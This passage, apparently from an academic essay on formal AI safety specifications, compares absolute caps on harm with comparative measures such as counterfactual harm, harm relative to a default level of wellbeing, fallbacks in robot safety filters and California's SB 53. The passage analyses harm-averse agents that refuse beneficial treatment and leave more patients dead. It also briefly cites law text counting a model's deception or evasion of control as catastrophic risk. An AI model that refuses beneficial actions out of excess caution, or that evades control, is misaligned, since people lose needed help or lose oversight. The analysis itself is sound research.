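|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 in a million | 1.10% | 52.5% |
| 0.7 | 2.01 | 2.01 in a million | 1.99% | 66.8% |
| 2.25 | 9.49 | 9.49 in a million | 8.75% | 90.5% |

This can be sensible for rare catastrophes. If H is a pandemic that would kill ten million people, an extra 9 in a million means 90 more expected deaths, whereas a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in the risk of one patient's death means 0.4 more. But the formula doesn't include the size of the disaster, so designers would have to choose α separately for each H. A limit on the difference in probability has the opposite weakness, because a limit of 0.001 would allow a risk of 1 in a million to grow a thousandfold. For an event whose background risk might already be high, a small α together with an absolute cap is safer, though the cap brings back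 the problem of background harm.

Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so Bengio, Richardson and colleagues replace any probability below a small number ε with ε, and treat probabilities near 1 similarly. If ε were 1 in 100,000, a rise from 1 to 10 in a million would score zero, because both probabilities would be treated as 10 in a million. Designers of a guardrail against rare events therefore need an ε well below the background risk and a predictor accurate enough to tell such small probabilities apart.

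Small increases also accumulate. When the context includes earlier answers, the guardrail compares each new answer with silence after all the previous ones, so the baseline rises. Fifty answers that each added just under 0.1 to the log-odds could together multiply the odds by almost 150. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the whole deployment, using a system that never answers as the baseline. They point out that meeting the limit on single answers doesn't guarantee meeting the second, so someone must check or assume that each deployment does.

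The comparison for a single answer has another gap, because it changes one answer and leaves the system's rule for all other questions unchanged. Suppose the system would give a user the same dangerous instructions in response to either of two questions. Withholding one answer then makes little difference, since the user can get the other, so each answer scores close to zero and the guardrail may release both. This is the preemption problem from the philosophy of harm, and the comparison with a system that never answers avoids it.

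### Predictions for two actions

Excess risk is much easier to estimate than counterfactual harm. It requires the probability of harm if the system acts and the probability of harm if it takes the default action. A randomised trial can estimate both from different groups of patients, so nobody needs to know what would have happened to any particular patient. Both probabilities must still predict the effects of interventions. If doctors had withheld a drug only from their sickest patients, the death rate among untreated patients would make the drug look safer than it is.

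Counterfactual harm also depends on how each person's outcomes with and without treatment are related. Kallus's *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives the tightest possible limits on the fraction of people a treatment harms, given unlimited data. Suppose 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment. Anyone harmed must be among the 20% who die when treated, so the treatment harms at most 20% of patients. It harms none if everyone in that group would have died anyway. The data are consistent with any value from 0% to 20%, and both treatments in the disease case fall within that range.

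Facts about the patients can narrow the range. If a blood test showed exactly who would recover unaided, doctors could treat those people in a trial and count how many died. But Kallus proves that the data determine the fraction only in cases like this, where the facts recorded about each person make the outcome certain under at least one of the two options.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, give another reason to prefer a comparison of this simpler kind. They imagine three ways of managing latent tuberculosis:

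| | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis | 1/2 recover, with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | 1/6 recover, without side effects |

Death ranks lowest, followed by extensive resistance, resistance to weak antibiotics, latent disease, and the two kinds of recovery. At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds would do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched whenever at least as many patients would gain as would lose could therefore go from nothing to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to nothing.

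Excess risk can't produce this circle because it gives each option a single number, its probability of harm. But gains to some patients can cancel out losses to others. The reversing drug, for example, has an excess risk of zero although it kills half of the people who take it. Kallus writes that a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'" This matters if the specification is meant to protect each person rather than to limit total harm.

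### When the definition of harm contains the comparison

A cap can look absolute even when the event it caps is defined comparatively. The Bayesian bound on the probability of harm, for example, works for any event that either happens or doesn't. Bengio and colleagues deliberately left the definition of harm open and cited the comparative definitions of Richens and Beckers as possibilities. The harm event H could be "the patient dies from this dose and would have lived without it". The proof would be unchanged, but each theory would then have to assign a probability to that counterfactual.

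Ordinary wording can also introduce a baseline. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest treating it as a harmful event if the system's actions "meaningfully reduce" people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. A verifier would need to know whether that means less than yesterday, or less than if the system had done nothing. Another suggested event is severe mental-health harm to "initially healthy" users, which makes each user's earlier health the baseline. A third, that one actor holds more than a set amount of resources, could be absolute, except that it applies only when the system has caused the concentration.

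California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, includes a comparison of this kind within a fixed threshold. The law requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

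The law doesn't count a risk if it comes from information that the public can already get elsewhere in much the same form, unless the only other sources are themselves foundation models (broadly trained, general-purpose AI models). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

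Suppose a model gives someone a recipe for a chemical weapon that could kill sixty people. Although this is above the law's fixed threshold of fifty deaths, whether it is a catastrophic risk under the law may still depend on whether the recipe is already publicly accessible, for example in a library book. This baseline is narrower than a full counterfactual comparison because it doesn't require asking whether this person would have found the book.

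In SB 53, the words "other than a foundation model" also prevent a company from defending its model's answer on the grounds that a rival's model gives the same one. Suppose the risk of an attack is 1 in a million if no AI model gives out a recipe and 10 in a million if any does. If rival models already give it out, withholding it might lower the risk only to 9 in a million, since most attackers would ask a rival. Under the 2026 guardrail, the answer would then score about ln(10/9), or 0.11, instead of ln(10), or 2.30. If ten companies used that guardrail with a limit of 0.2, each could keep releasing the recipe because the others did.

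The same law's definition of a critical safety incident includes deception by a model when the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The definition gives no baseline for the increase.

### When the specification rejects every action

If the risk of death is capped at 0.1, the doctor in the disease case has no acceptable option. A dosing system that responded by doing nothing would choose the worst of the three options. It could instead hand the decision to a person, or pick the option with the lowest risk, as a rulebook does when every course of events breaks some rule. Ranking the options against each other needs no baseline, but a revised cap such as "no more than 0.05 above the lowest risk available" would use the best available action as its baseline.

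Simple experiments avoid the problem. In the exploding bandit, the episode ended when the guardrail blocked every arm, and ending it did no harm because nothing existed outside the game.

Engineers have to construct a safe way for a robot to stop. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods for doing this. Each starts with a set of safe states and a smaller "terminal" set inside it, such as "stationary in a clear lane". A backup policy must keep the robot in the terminal set once it is there, and bring it back from nearby states within a fixed time without letting it leave the safe set.

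Two of the methods, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper, check a plan by simulating it for a while and then simulating the backup policy. The plan passes if the robot stays in the safe set throughout and ends in the terminal set. The check tests whether the robot can still switch safely to the backup, not whether the plan is better or worse than the backup.

Model predictive shielding makes the robot cautious because it simulates the plan for only one short update interval before switching to the backup policy. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its backup policy is to brake in a straight line at 4 m/s², which takes 50 metres. An obstacle is 45 metres ahead, and the planned path steers round it. Model predictive shielding rejects the plan because braking after one interval would hit the obstacle, even though steering would have been safe. Gatekeeper also simulates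 later switching times, including one where the car passes the obstacle and then brakes in the clear lane, so it lets the car continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the planner proceed in every state where model predictive shielding does.

A fallback can be dangerous if engineers don't plan for it. For an aircraft, the states with zero altitude and zero speed form a safe set because a landed aircraft can stay where it is, but it has to land first. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, a 2023 paper on fallback control, warns that a naively executed fallback can create additional hazards, and presents a method that changes a robot's normal behaviour so that a safe fallback always remains possible.

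Regulators also rely on fallbacks. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced recommendations that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Shutdown is a good fallback for a chatbot that people use to draft letters, but a worse one for a model that runs hospital equipment, unless the hospital has prepared to work without it.

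### Is a safe fallback a weaker assumption than a baseline?

Fallbacks and baselines both require someone to pick out a special action, often "do nothing", so a critic could say that a fallback is a baseline under another name. The best reply is that a fallback has to meet a much simpler requirement, because the designer must show only that it stays within the safe set from the states where the system might use it. A comparative specification needs an estimate of how much harm the default action would do in every situation where the system makes a choice, and this estimate affects every verdict.

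Mistakes in choosing a fallback and a baseline have opposite effects. If engineers choose a poor fallback but know its limits, fewer plans pass the check and the system becomes more cautious. If they choose a harmful default action as the baseline, more actions pass. For example, a treatment that kills 40% of patients can pass when the default kills 50%.

The choice of fallback also doesn't change what counts as harm under an absolute definition. One engineer might have a car brake in its lane as a fallback, and another might have it pull over. Their specifications would allow different manoeuvres, but a collision would count as harm in both. Under a comparative definition, changing the default action can turn the same outcome from a harm into a benefit.

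The 2026 guardrail uses silence as both the fallback and the baseline. A fallback only has to be safe, but using silence as a baseline requires knowing its probability of harm, which depends on what the user does next and how other companies' systems answer.

This reply is convincing where a safe fallback exists. It is much less convincing when a patient may die whatever the system does, or when stopping a robot would be dangerous, a problem that comes up again with control tasks in a later section. The reply also depends on an accurate world model. If engineers wrongly believe that the fallback is safe, the system will use it when safety matters most.

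### Which specifications pass

Applied to the earlier examples, the three questions give these answers:

| Specification | Does background harm count? | If the system may not act | Comparison in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No login without valid credentials | No | Nobody gets in, which is safe unless access is urgent | None |
| Synthesizer never prints a listed sequence | No | The job stops, which is safe | None |
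| Dose never exceeds 50 mg | No | A lower dose or none, which is unsafe for some patients | None |
| Car keeps its minimum distance | No | The car brakes, which is safe if the car behind keeps its distance | None |
| Death within thirty days below 0.1% | Yes | No treatment, which may be the most dangerous option | None |
| Coding agent "causes" unacceptable harm less than once in 10,000 quarters | No | The agent stops, which is usually safe | "Causes" |

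The synthesizer passes most clearly, because its rule covers only what the machine prints, and printing nothing doesn't start an outbreak. The login rule passes wherever nobody needs to get in quickly, but it may fail when, for example, a nurse is locked out of a drug cabinet. The car passes on the road under the distance rule's existing assumptions about other drivers.

The dose limit and the cap on deaths are worded without a comparison, and a verifier can check both as written. They fail because a patient may need the drug. To justify withholding it, the hospital has to compare what happens with and without treatment, even if the formula doesn't include that comparison.

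## Measuring harm against a default action

A hospital could include a comparison between treatment and no treatment in its specification. Richens and colleagues define counterfactual harm by making this comparison for each patient, so their measure distinguishes the two treatments that a cap on deaths cannot. But it depends on facts that no trial can establish, and statisticians disagree about whether doctors should use it.

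### The formula

The calculation needs a structural causal model of the situation, a utility function U that scores outcomes for the person affected, and a default action ā. Suppose an agent takes action a in context x, meaning everything relevant that the action can't influence, such as the patient's medical history. If the outcome is y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)),

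summed over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. The first factor is the probability of y* given what actually happened. To find it, one works out from a, x and y what the noise in the model could have been, then reruns the model with ā. The second factor is how much better off the person would have been. It is zero if the person would have been worse off, so a benefit in one possible course of events can't cancel a harm in another.

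This formula scores an action after the fact. Averaging h over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit, b, and the first theorem in *Counterfactual harm* connects the two:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a].

An agent that maximises expected utility considers only the difference between expected benefit and expected harm, so it will accept any amount of extra harm that comes with an equal amount of extra benefit. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for harm, which gives the *harm-penalised utility* V = U − λh, where h is the harm and λ is the agent's harm aversion. With λ = 2, the agent accepts one unit of expected harm only if it comes with at least three units of expected benefit.

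### A verdict on the two treatments

In the disease case, the model gives each patient three hidden traits, independent of one another. Half of patients are robust, meaning that they would recover unaided. Treatment 1 doesn't work on 40% of patients, and 20% have a fatal allergy to Treatment 2. For every hundred patients, on average:

| | Live either way | Saved by treatment | Harmed by treatment | Die either way |
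|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

With no treatment as the default action, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. Survival rates don't distinguish the treatments because benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, but any λ above zero distinguishes them.

Treatment 2 kills twenty patients in a hundred, but the formula counts only ten of those deaths as harm, because the other ten patients would have died of the disease anyway. An absolute predicate such as "dead of poisoning" would count all twenty.

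If Treatment 1 is unavailable, harm aversion can lead to more deaths. Treatment 2 then scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, while no treatment, the default action, scores 0.5 because it does no harm compared with itself. An agent with λ above 3 therefore leaves the patients untreated, and fifty in a hundred die instead of twenty. A cap of 0.25 on the probability of death would have required Treatment 2.

### Harm along one path

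The basic formula assigns no harm in cases of preemption. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, the harm is zero because Bob would have lost them anyway. Richens and colleagues handle this with an optional fourth input that specifies which causal paths to include. If Eve's behaviour is held fixed as it actually was, she steals nothing. Bob would then have kept his clubs had Alice done nothing, so Alice's theft counts as a harm.

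They also describe two cases with identical equations. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. Alice seems to harm Bob in the first case but not in the second. The formula can match both judgements if its user holds Eve's behaviour fixed for the theft and lets it vary for the shooting, but the equations don't determine which to do because they are the same in both cases. A specification writer has to decide case by case, and a verifier has no way to check the decision.

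### The investment assistant

An agent can behave strangely if its objective doesn't distinguish losses it causes from losses that would have happened anyway. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give back the $80.

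A common way to make such an assistant cautious is to subtract a penalty proportional to the variance of the return. With a penalty of 0.004 per unit of variance, the options score as follows:

| Action | Expected return | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the investment alone | $100 | 60 |
| Multiply it by 1.25 (the best multiple) | $125 | 62.5 |
| Add $10 | $110 | 70 |
| Cancel it | $80 | 80 |

The assistant cancels the investment, although the trade would have left Alice $10 better off whatever the market did. No other penalty value makes it choose the trade. If the value is below about 0.0031, the assistant multiplies the investment by at least 1.6, and above that it cancels. The penalty applies to all the risk in the outcome, including the risk Alice had already chosen to take.

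A harm-averse assistant compares each action with leaving the investment alone. The trade does no harm. Cancelling does about $51 of expected harm, because Alice loses any return above $80. Multiplying the investment by 20 does about $158, because it also multiplies any loss by 20. The assistant makes the trade if λ is above about 11.9. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20. Even an assistant that demands $11 of benefit for each $1 of harm therefore takes a 16% chance of making a loss twenty times as large.

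The example is a good argument for a baseline, but a weaker one for asking what would have happened to Alice in the same market. A simpler fix is to penalise only variance above what Alice's investment already had. At 0.004, the trade then scores 110, the best multiple 102.5, and cancelling 80. This comparison needs only a separate prediction of each action's outcomes.

### When an objective looks only at outcomes

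Richens and colleagues argue that no such repair can work everywhere. They call an action *strictly harmful* if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if an agent could maximise it by taking such an action. A *factual objective* scores an action by the context and the actual outcome, without reference to what would have happened otherwise.

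Three theorems follow:

- *Theorem 2:* The expected harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful, in any environment, for any λ above zero.
- *Theorem 3:* For a user's own utility function, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes maximising it strictly harmful.
- *Theorem 4:* The same is true of every factual objective.

Theorems 3 and 4 assume that outcomes matter enough to the user that, for any two of the relevant actions, the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of the other. The relevant actions are the default action and one alternative in Theorem 3, and the default action and two alternatives in Theorem 4.

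Theorem 2 holds because any other action with at least as much utility and less harm would have a higher penalised score, so the agent would have chosen it instead.

Theorem 4 relies on two worlds that have identical outcome records but differ in who is harmed. Suppose half of patients with a disease survive, whether they take Drug A, Drug B or nothing. In the first world, Drug A is the reversing drug, which saves everyone who would have died and kills everyone who would have lived. In the second, it has no effect. Survival on Drug B is unrelated to whether the patient would have survived without it.

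| | Survival in both worlds | Harm in the first world | Harm in the second world |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Drug A | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Drug B | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A factual objective must give each drug the same score in both worlds. If it ranks Drug A at least as high as Drug B, an agent choosing between them may pick A in the first world, which is strictly harmful. If it ranks B higher, the agent picks B in the second world, where A would have harmed nobody. Retraining in the new world doesn't help, because the survival records are the same in both.

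An objective that always gives the default action the highest score is factual but never strictly harmful, because the default action does zero harm and no action can do less. The proof excludes this exception to the theorem by restricting which actions the agent can choose. The theorem therefore may not apply to a machine that stops whenever it is in doubt, if stopping is the default action.

Theorem 4 uses the comparative formula to define "harmful" in its conclusion. Half the patients die under each of the three options, so if harm is defined as death, an agent that picks any of them makes no mistake in either world. The theorem therefore shows that no score based on outcomes can match the comparative definition in every environment. It counts against absolute predicates only if killing people who would have lived is worse than letting the same number die of the disease.

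A defender of absolute predicates can object that the harm-penalised agent also makes choices that are harmful by an absolute definition. With λ = 4, the agent prefers no treatment to Treatment 2, even though thirty more patients per hundred die without treatment. Theorem 4 also shows only that a bad shift exists, not how often one would occur in practice.

### Choosing a drug dose

Richens and colleagues tested the penalty on a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, fitted in a meta-analysis of randomised trials. The outcome y is the improvement in a patient's symptoms, on a standard scale, at a daily dose of a milligrams:

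y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε.

Here f is a smooth curve and ε is noise. θ₁ averages 0.937 and θ₂ averages −1.156, so the benefit rises with the dose, levels off and then falls. Both numbers vary around their averages, so a few patients do worse on the drug than they would have without it. The default action is a dose of zero.

Average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. An even lower dose, about 16.3 mg by the model's parameters, reduces expected harm by 90% and average improvement by only 2%.

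The 90% reduction applies to a harm that was already very small. At 19.3 mg, the average improvement is about 10.4 points and the expected harm is about 0.005 points, because only about 0.4% of patients would have done better without the drug. Reducing that harm by 90% lowers the average improvement by about 0.2 points, over forty times the harm it prevents. This is why it takes such a large λ to move the dose by two milligrams. The utility function covers only symptoms, so the calculation leaves out side effects.

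The harm figures depend on treating the spread in θ₁ and θ₂ as differences between patients. But the meta-analysis pooled differences in average outcomes between groups, and group averages don't show how much individual patients vary. The study shows that a harm penalty can change a dose, but it is weak evidence about how many people the higher dose would hurt.

### What survival rates can reveal

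The figure of 0.1 for Treatment 2 also depends on the assumption that allergic patients are just as robust as other patients. Without it, the survival rates are consistent with any harm from 0 to 0.2, as Kallus's limits imply.

A table shows where those limits come from. Let h be the number of patients harmed in every hundred. The survival rates with and without treatment fix the totals and leave only h unknown:

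| | Would live with treatment | Would die with treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would live untreated | 50 − h | h | 50 |
| Would die untreated | 30 + h | 20 − h | 50 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

No entry can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 20. In general, if Y = 1 means survival,

max(0, P(Y_ā = 1) − P(Y_a = 1)) ≤ expected harm ≤ min(P(Y_ā = 1), P(Y_a = 0)).

Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound when nobody knows the causal model. This guarantees that the agent never does more harm for a given benefit than λ allows. However, the upper bound is 0.2 for both treatments, so both score 0.8 − 0.2λ and the agent can no longer tell them apart. An agent with λ above 1.5 would refuse even Treatment 1, which harms nobody.

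The two bounds are equal when the default action is certain to be safe. P(Y_ā = 1) is then 1, and both bounds equal P(Y_a = 0), the probability of the bad outcome. A DNA synthesizer that prints nothing can't start an outbreak, so any outbreak from a sequence it prints is also a counterfactual harm. In that case the comparative predicate and the outcome prohibition agree, so the simpler outcome prohibition is enough. They differ when the default action might itself end badly, as it often does in medicine, and this is also when counterfactual harm becomes hard to measure.

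### Should doctors use individual counterfactuals?

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided" and expect real harm if anyone applies it. They defend standard statistical decision theory, in which a doctor predicts the outcome of each treatment and picks the treatment with the best predicted outcome.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, set out the objections in more detail, though they say they promote neither side. They contrast counterfactual harm with "interventionist" harm, which a treatment does when it gives worse expected results than no treatment for patients with the same known features. If the only outcome is death, this means the treatment raises the risk of death within that group. Neither treatment in the disease case does interventionist harm.

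Their bluntest objection is that when policymakers use counterfactual harm, "in general, more people will die". A doctor who must limit harm as well as deaths sometimes has to reject the treatment with the fewest deaths, as when refusing Treatment 2 leads to thirty extra deaths. A supporter of counterfactual harm can reply that deaths caused by a doctor matter more than deaths from disease. Calculation cannot refute that moral position, but patients may not share it, and λ determines how many extra deaths result from adopting it.

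They also object that nobody can check the results. When a patient takes Treatment 2 and dies, nobody can tell whether the disease would have been fatal, so a hospital can't compare two policies by the harm they actually did. This is an even bigger problem for a formal safety specification, because if the proof of safety rested on a wrong assumption about allergies, nobody could discover the mistake even from decades of survival records.

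Because the true harm is uncertain, Treatment 2 could score anywhere from 0.3 above no treatment to 0.1 below it when λ = 2. A doctor who guards against the worst case would withhold it, while one who minimises the largest possible regret would give it, because wrongly withholding it could lower the score by 0.3 and wrongly giving it by only 0.1. As Sarvet and Stensrud point out, someone has to choose between such rules, and a doctor who uses expected outcomes doesn't face this choice.

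Supporters of counterfactuals point out that courts already use them in malpractice cases, which ask whether a patient would have been fine "but for" the doctor's actions. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that if liability requires certainty, a court needs only two predictions, that the patient was sure to live without the treatment and that the patient was sure to die with it. This is a special case of the closed range above.

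### Adding records of ordinary care

Data from outside a trial can narrow the range. Suppose that in ordinary care 10% of patients decline Treatment 2 and all of them survive, while 12% of all patients die. If the trial drew on the same population, 20% would have died had everyone taken the treatment. Declining it therefore saved at least 8% of all patients, so the harm is at least 0.08.

Whatever their reasons, those patients' choice to decline carries information about their health, and a counterfactual analysis can use it. Mueller and Pearl presented a case of this kind, in which only the counterfactual analysis seemed to detect a harmful treatment, and called the approach "vital" for good decisions.

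*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) replies that they had given the extra records only to the counterfactual analysis. In the example above, a standard analysis using those records also reveals the danger. Of the twenty deaths per hundred that universal treatment would cause, twelve occur among the ninety patients who accept it. The other eight must be among the ten who decline, so treatment would kill 80% of that group, none of whom die without it. The doctor should therefore respect their refusal, a conclusion that requires no claim about any individual.

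The rejoinder proves that, under Mueller and Pearl's own minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree on whether there is harm. This removes one reason to think counterfactuals are necessary. But it doesn't settle the original disease case, where the trial data don't establish harm under either approach and only the assumption about allergies makes Treatment 2 worse.

### Are harm-averse preferences coherent?

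Some critics go further and say that preferences based on counterfactuals are irrational. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) responds to an example from Gelman and Mikhaeil in which someone must play Russian roulette with either a 1/6 or a 1/7 chance of death. The player's utility function gives the first option a full point if it saves a life that the second would have lost, and gives the second half a point for the reverse. If the outcomes are independent, the first option scores 5/6 × 1/7, or about 0.12, and the second scores half of 1/6 × 6/7, or about 0.07, so the player picks the option with the higher chance of death.

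Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a bail decision. A judge can either release a defendant or impose cash bail. Of those released, 83% avoid rearrest, compared with 86% of those on bail. If the outcomes are again independent, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of defendants and causes one for about 12%. A judge who thinks causing a rearrest is much worse than failing to prevent one may reasonably choose release.

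The courtroom example shows that such a preference isn't always absurd, but not that the judge needs counterfactuals. Koch and colleagues note that an ordinary utility function can lead to the same choice if it subtracts a fixed amount for the second option. A utility function that is sensible for bail decisions is still a bad one for roulette.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are the standard conditions for consistent preferences under risk. One of them, transitivity, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Koch and colleagues' main result is a proof that expected counterfactual utility satisfies all the axioms if the preferences are over complete descriptions of what would happen under every action. Violations can appear when someone looks only at the outcomes that actually occur.

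Measuring harm against a default action also helps with the circle of tuberculosis treatments that Sawant and Stensrud describe. The circle arises because each comparison uses a different option as the baseline. An agent that maximises harm-penalised utility with one fixed default action gives each option a single score, so its ranking of the options can't be circular.

Even if the agent's preferences are coherent, the data may not determine its expected score. Koch and colleagues use "additive" for the largest class of counterfactual utilities whose expected value the data can determine. For two treatments and a yes-or-no outcome, Sarvet and Stensrud give the condition that the changes in utility from treating a patient whom treatment harms and a patient whom it saves must add up to the same total as the changes for the two kinds of patient whose outcome it doesn't affect. Under the harm-penalised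 utility, those changes are −(1 + λ), 1, 0 and 0, so the condition holds only if λ = 0. Survival rates therefore determine the agent's expected score only when the agent applies no extra penalty for harm.

The charge of incoherence therefore fails, but the objections about extra deaths and unobservable harm remain.

### Inferring an agent's view of harm from its behaviour

A verifier could try to avoid some of this by observing an AI system and inferring what it believes about the harm it does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much such observation can reveal. The paper assumes that the system acts as if it had a causal model of the world, maximises expected utility under that model, and correctly predicts the effects of each decision in its training environment.

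The observer can then bound the harm that the system believes a decision does. The bounds are those derived above from survival rates, after correcting an error in the printed theorem, which uses the treated survival rate where its proof needs the death rate. In the disease case, the harm that the system believes either treatment does could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. A system that maximises survival would prescribe Treatment 2 whether it believed that the treatment harmed nobody or a fifth of patients.

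Beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues consider whether a person would have fared equally well under the same decision if they had belonged to a different group. With utility measured from 0 to 1, the range of possible differences always includes zero and has a width of 1. The observer can see each decision's outcome, but never sees the same person in another group.

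Predicting what the system will do in new conditions can be just as difficult. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI learns how two treatments affect patients, and doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit all the training data. Under one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the rates are 80% and 40%. The system's past behaviour doesn't show which model it uses, so nobody can predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that some part of the environment has changed, without learning how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision.

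Observing more behaviour in the same environment would not remove these limits. To verify a cap on counterfactual harm, someone has to supply a causal model or find a way to inspect the system's own, and then justify the model's assumptions about outcomes that nobody can observe.

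## Measuring harm against a default level of wellbeing

Beckers and colleagues define an action as harming someone if taking it, rather than some alternative, causes that person to end up below a default level of wellbeing. If harm instead meant leaving someone worse off than under a default action, the default action could never be harmful. A hospital whose default is no treatment could then send every patient home without harming anyone.

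### What counts as a cause

Under the but-for test, the simplest test of causation, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the action. This test wrongly implies that the drone did not cause the refugees' deaths by bombing them, because rebels were about to kill them anyway.

Beckers and colleagues use a definition by Halpern that allows some facts to stay as they actually were while the action changes. Action x, rather than alternative x′, is an *actual cause* of outcome o, rather than o′, under these conditions:

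- **AC1:** x and o both happened.
- **AC2:** For some set W of other variables, possibly empty, changing x to x′ while keeping W at its actual values gives o′.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of x would pass the same test. A single action satisfies this automatically.

In the drone case, the rebels killed nobody, because the refugees were already dead. If we remove the bomb but hold fixed that the rebels killed nobody, the refugees live. The bombing therefore caused their deaths.

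### Harm and strict harm

Let u(o) be the person's utility from outcome o, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let d be the default level. The definition of harm has three conditions:

- **H1:** u(o) < d.
- **H2:** There is an alternative x′ such that x rather than x′ caused o rather than some o′, and u(o) < u(o′).
- **H3:** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what x′ would have led to with nothing kept fixed.

An action that meets H1 and H2 harms the person. If it also meets H3 for the same alternative, it *strictly* harms them.

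Suppose a self-driving car comes up to a stationary car in its lane and steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob, its driver. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car. The default level of utility is 1.

H1 holds because Bob's utility of 0.5 is below the default of 1. For H2, the alternative is that the car does nothing. Bob's car did not actually hit the stationary car, and AC2 allows that fact to be held fixed, so in this alternative Bob is unhurt and H2 holds. H3 removes this artificial assumption. If the car had done nothing, it would have crashed and Bob's utility would have been 0, which is worse than 0.5, so H3 fails. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

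Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. The manufacturer left this option out because it assumes drivers need ten seconds to react, and the crash was eight seconds away. If alerting Bob is added as a third option, and he is right about his driving, that option gives a utility of 1 with nothing kept fixed. All three conditions then hold, so the car strictly harmed him.

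Beckers and colleagues want the definition to show where such a disagreement lies, not to settle it. But verification requires settling it, and the manufacturer probably writes the list of options. The shorter that list, the fewer cases of strict harm the verifier can find.

### The default level decides the verdict

Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. H2 holds because Robin would have been happier with the clubs. H1 fails because Robin has no reason to expect them, so the default is to have none. Batman therefore has not harmed Robin. If Robin were Batman's caddie and had received a new set every season, the default could reasonably include the clubs, and keeping them would harm Robin.

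A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The causal equations and utilities in both places are the same as in the golf-club case, and only the default d differs.

Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default d, and they consider this flexibility a strength. People who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may have different defaults in mind. This flexibility helps explain such disputes, but the writer of a specification has to choose d beforehand, and a company could set it low enough to certify that its system harmed almost nobody.

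### How much harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount of harm as

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

taking the largest value over all the alternatives and outcomes that satisfy the causal test.

Suppose Alice's restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is 20%, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so d = 0.2. Tips must be in cash, and Alice has only $5 in cash. If she leaves $1, the harm is min(0.2, 0.05) − 0.01 = 0.04. If she leaves all $5, there is no harm, although the waiter is still below the default. If she instead has $30 in cash, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, whereas an agent maximising the waiter's utility would hand over all $30. A system can therefore satisfy this measure completely and stop, which is the property Dalrymple and colleagues want in a specification.

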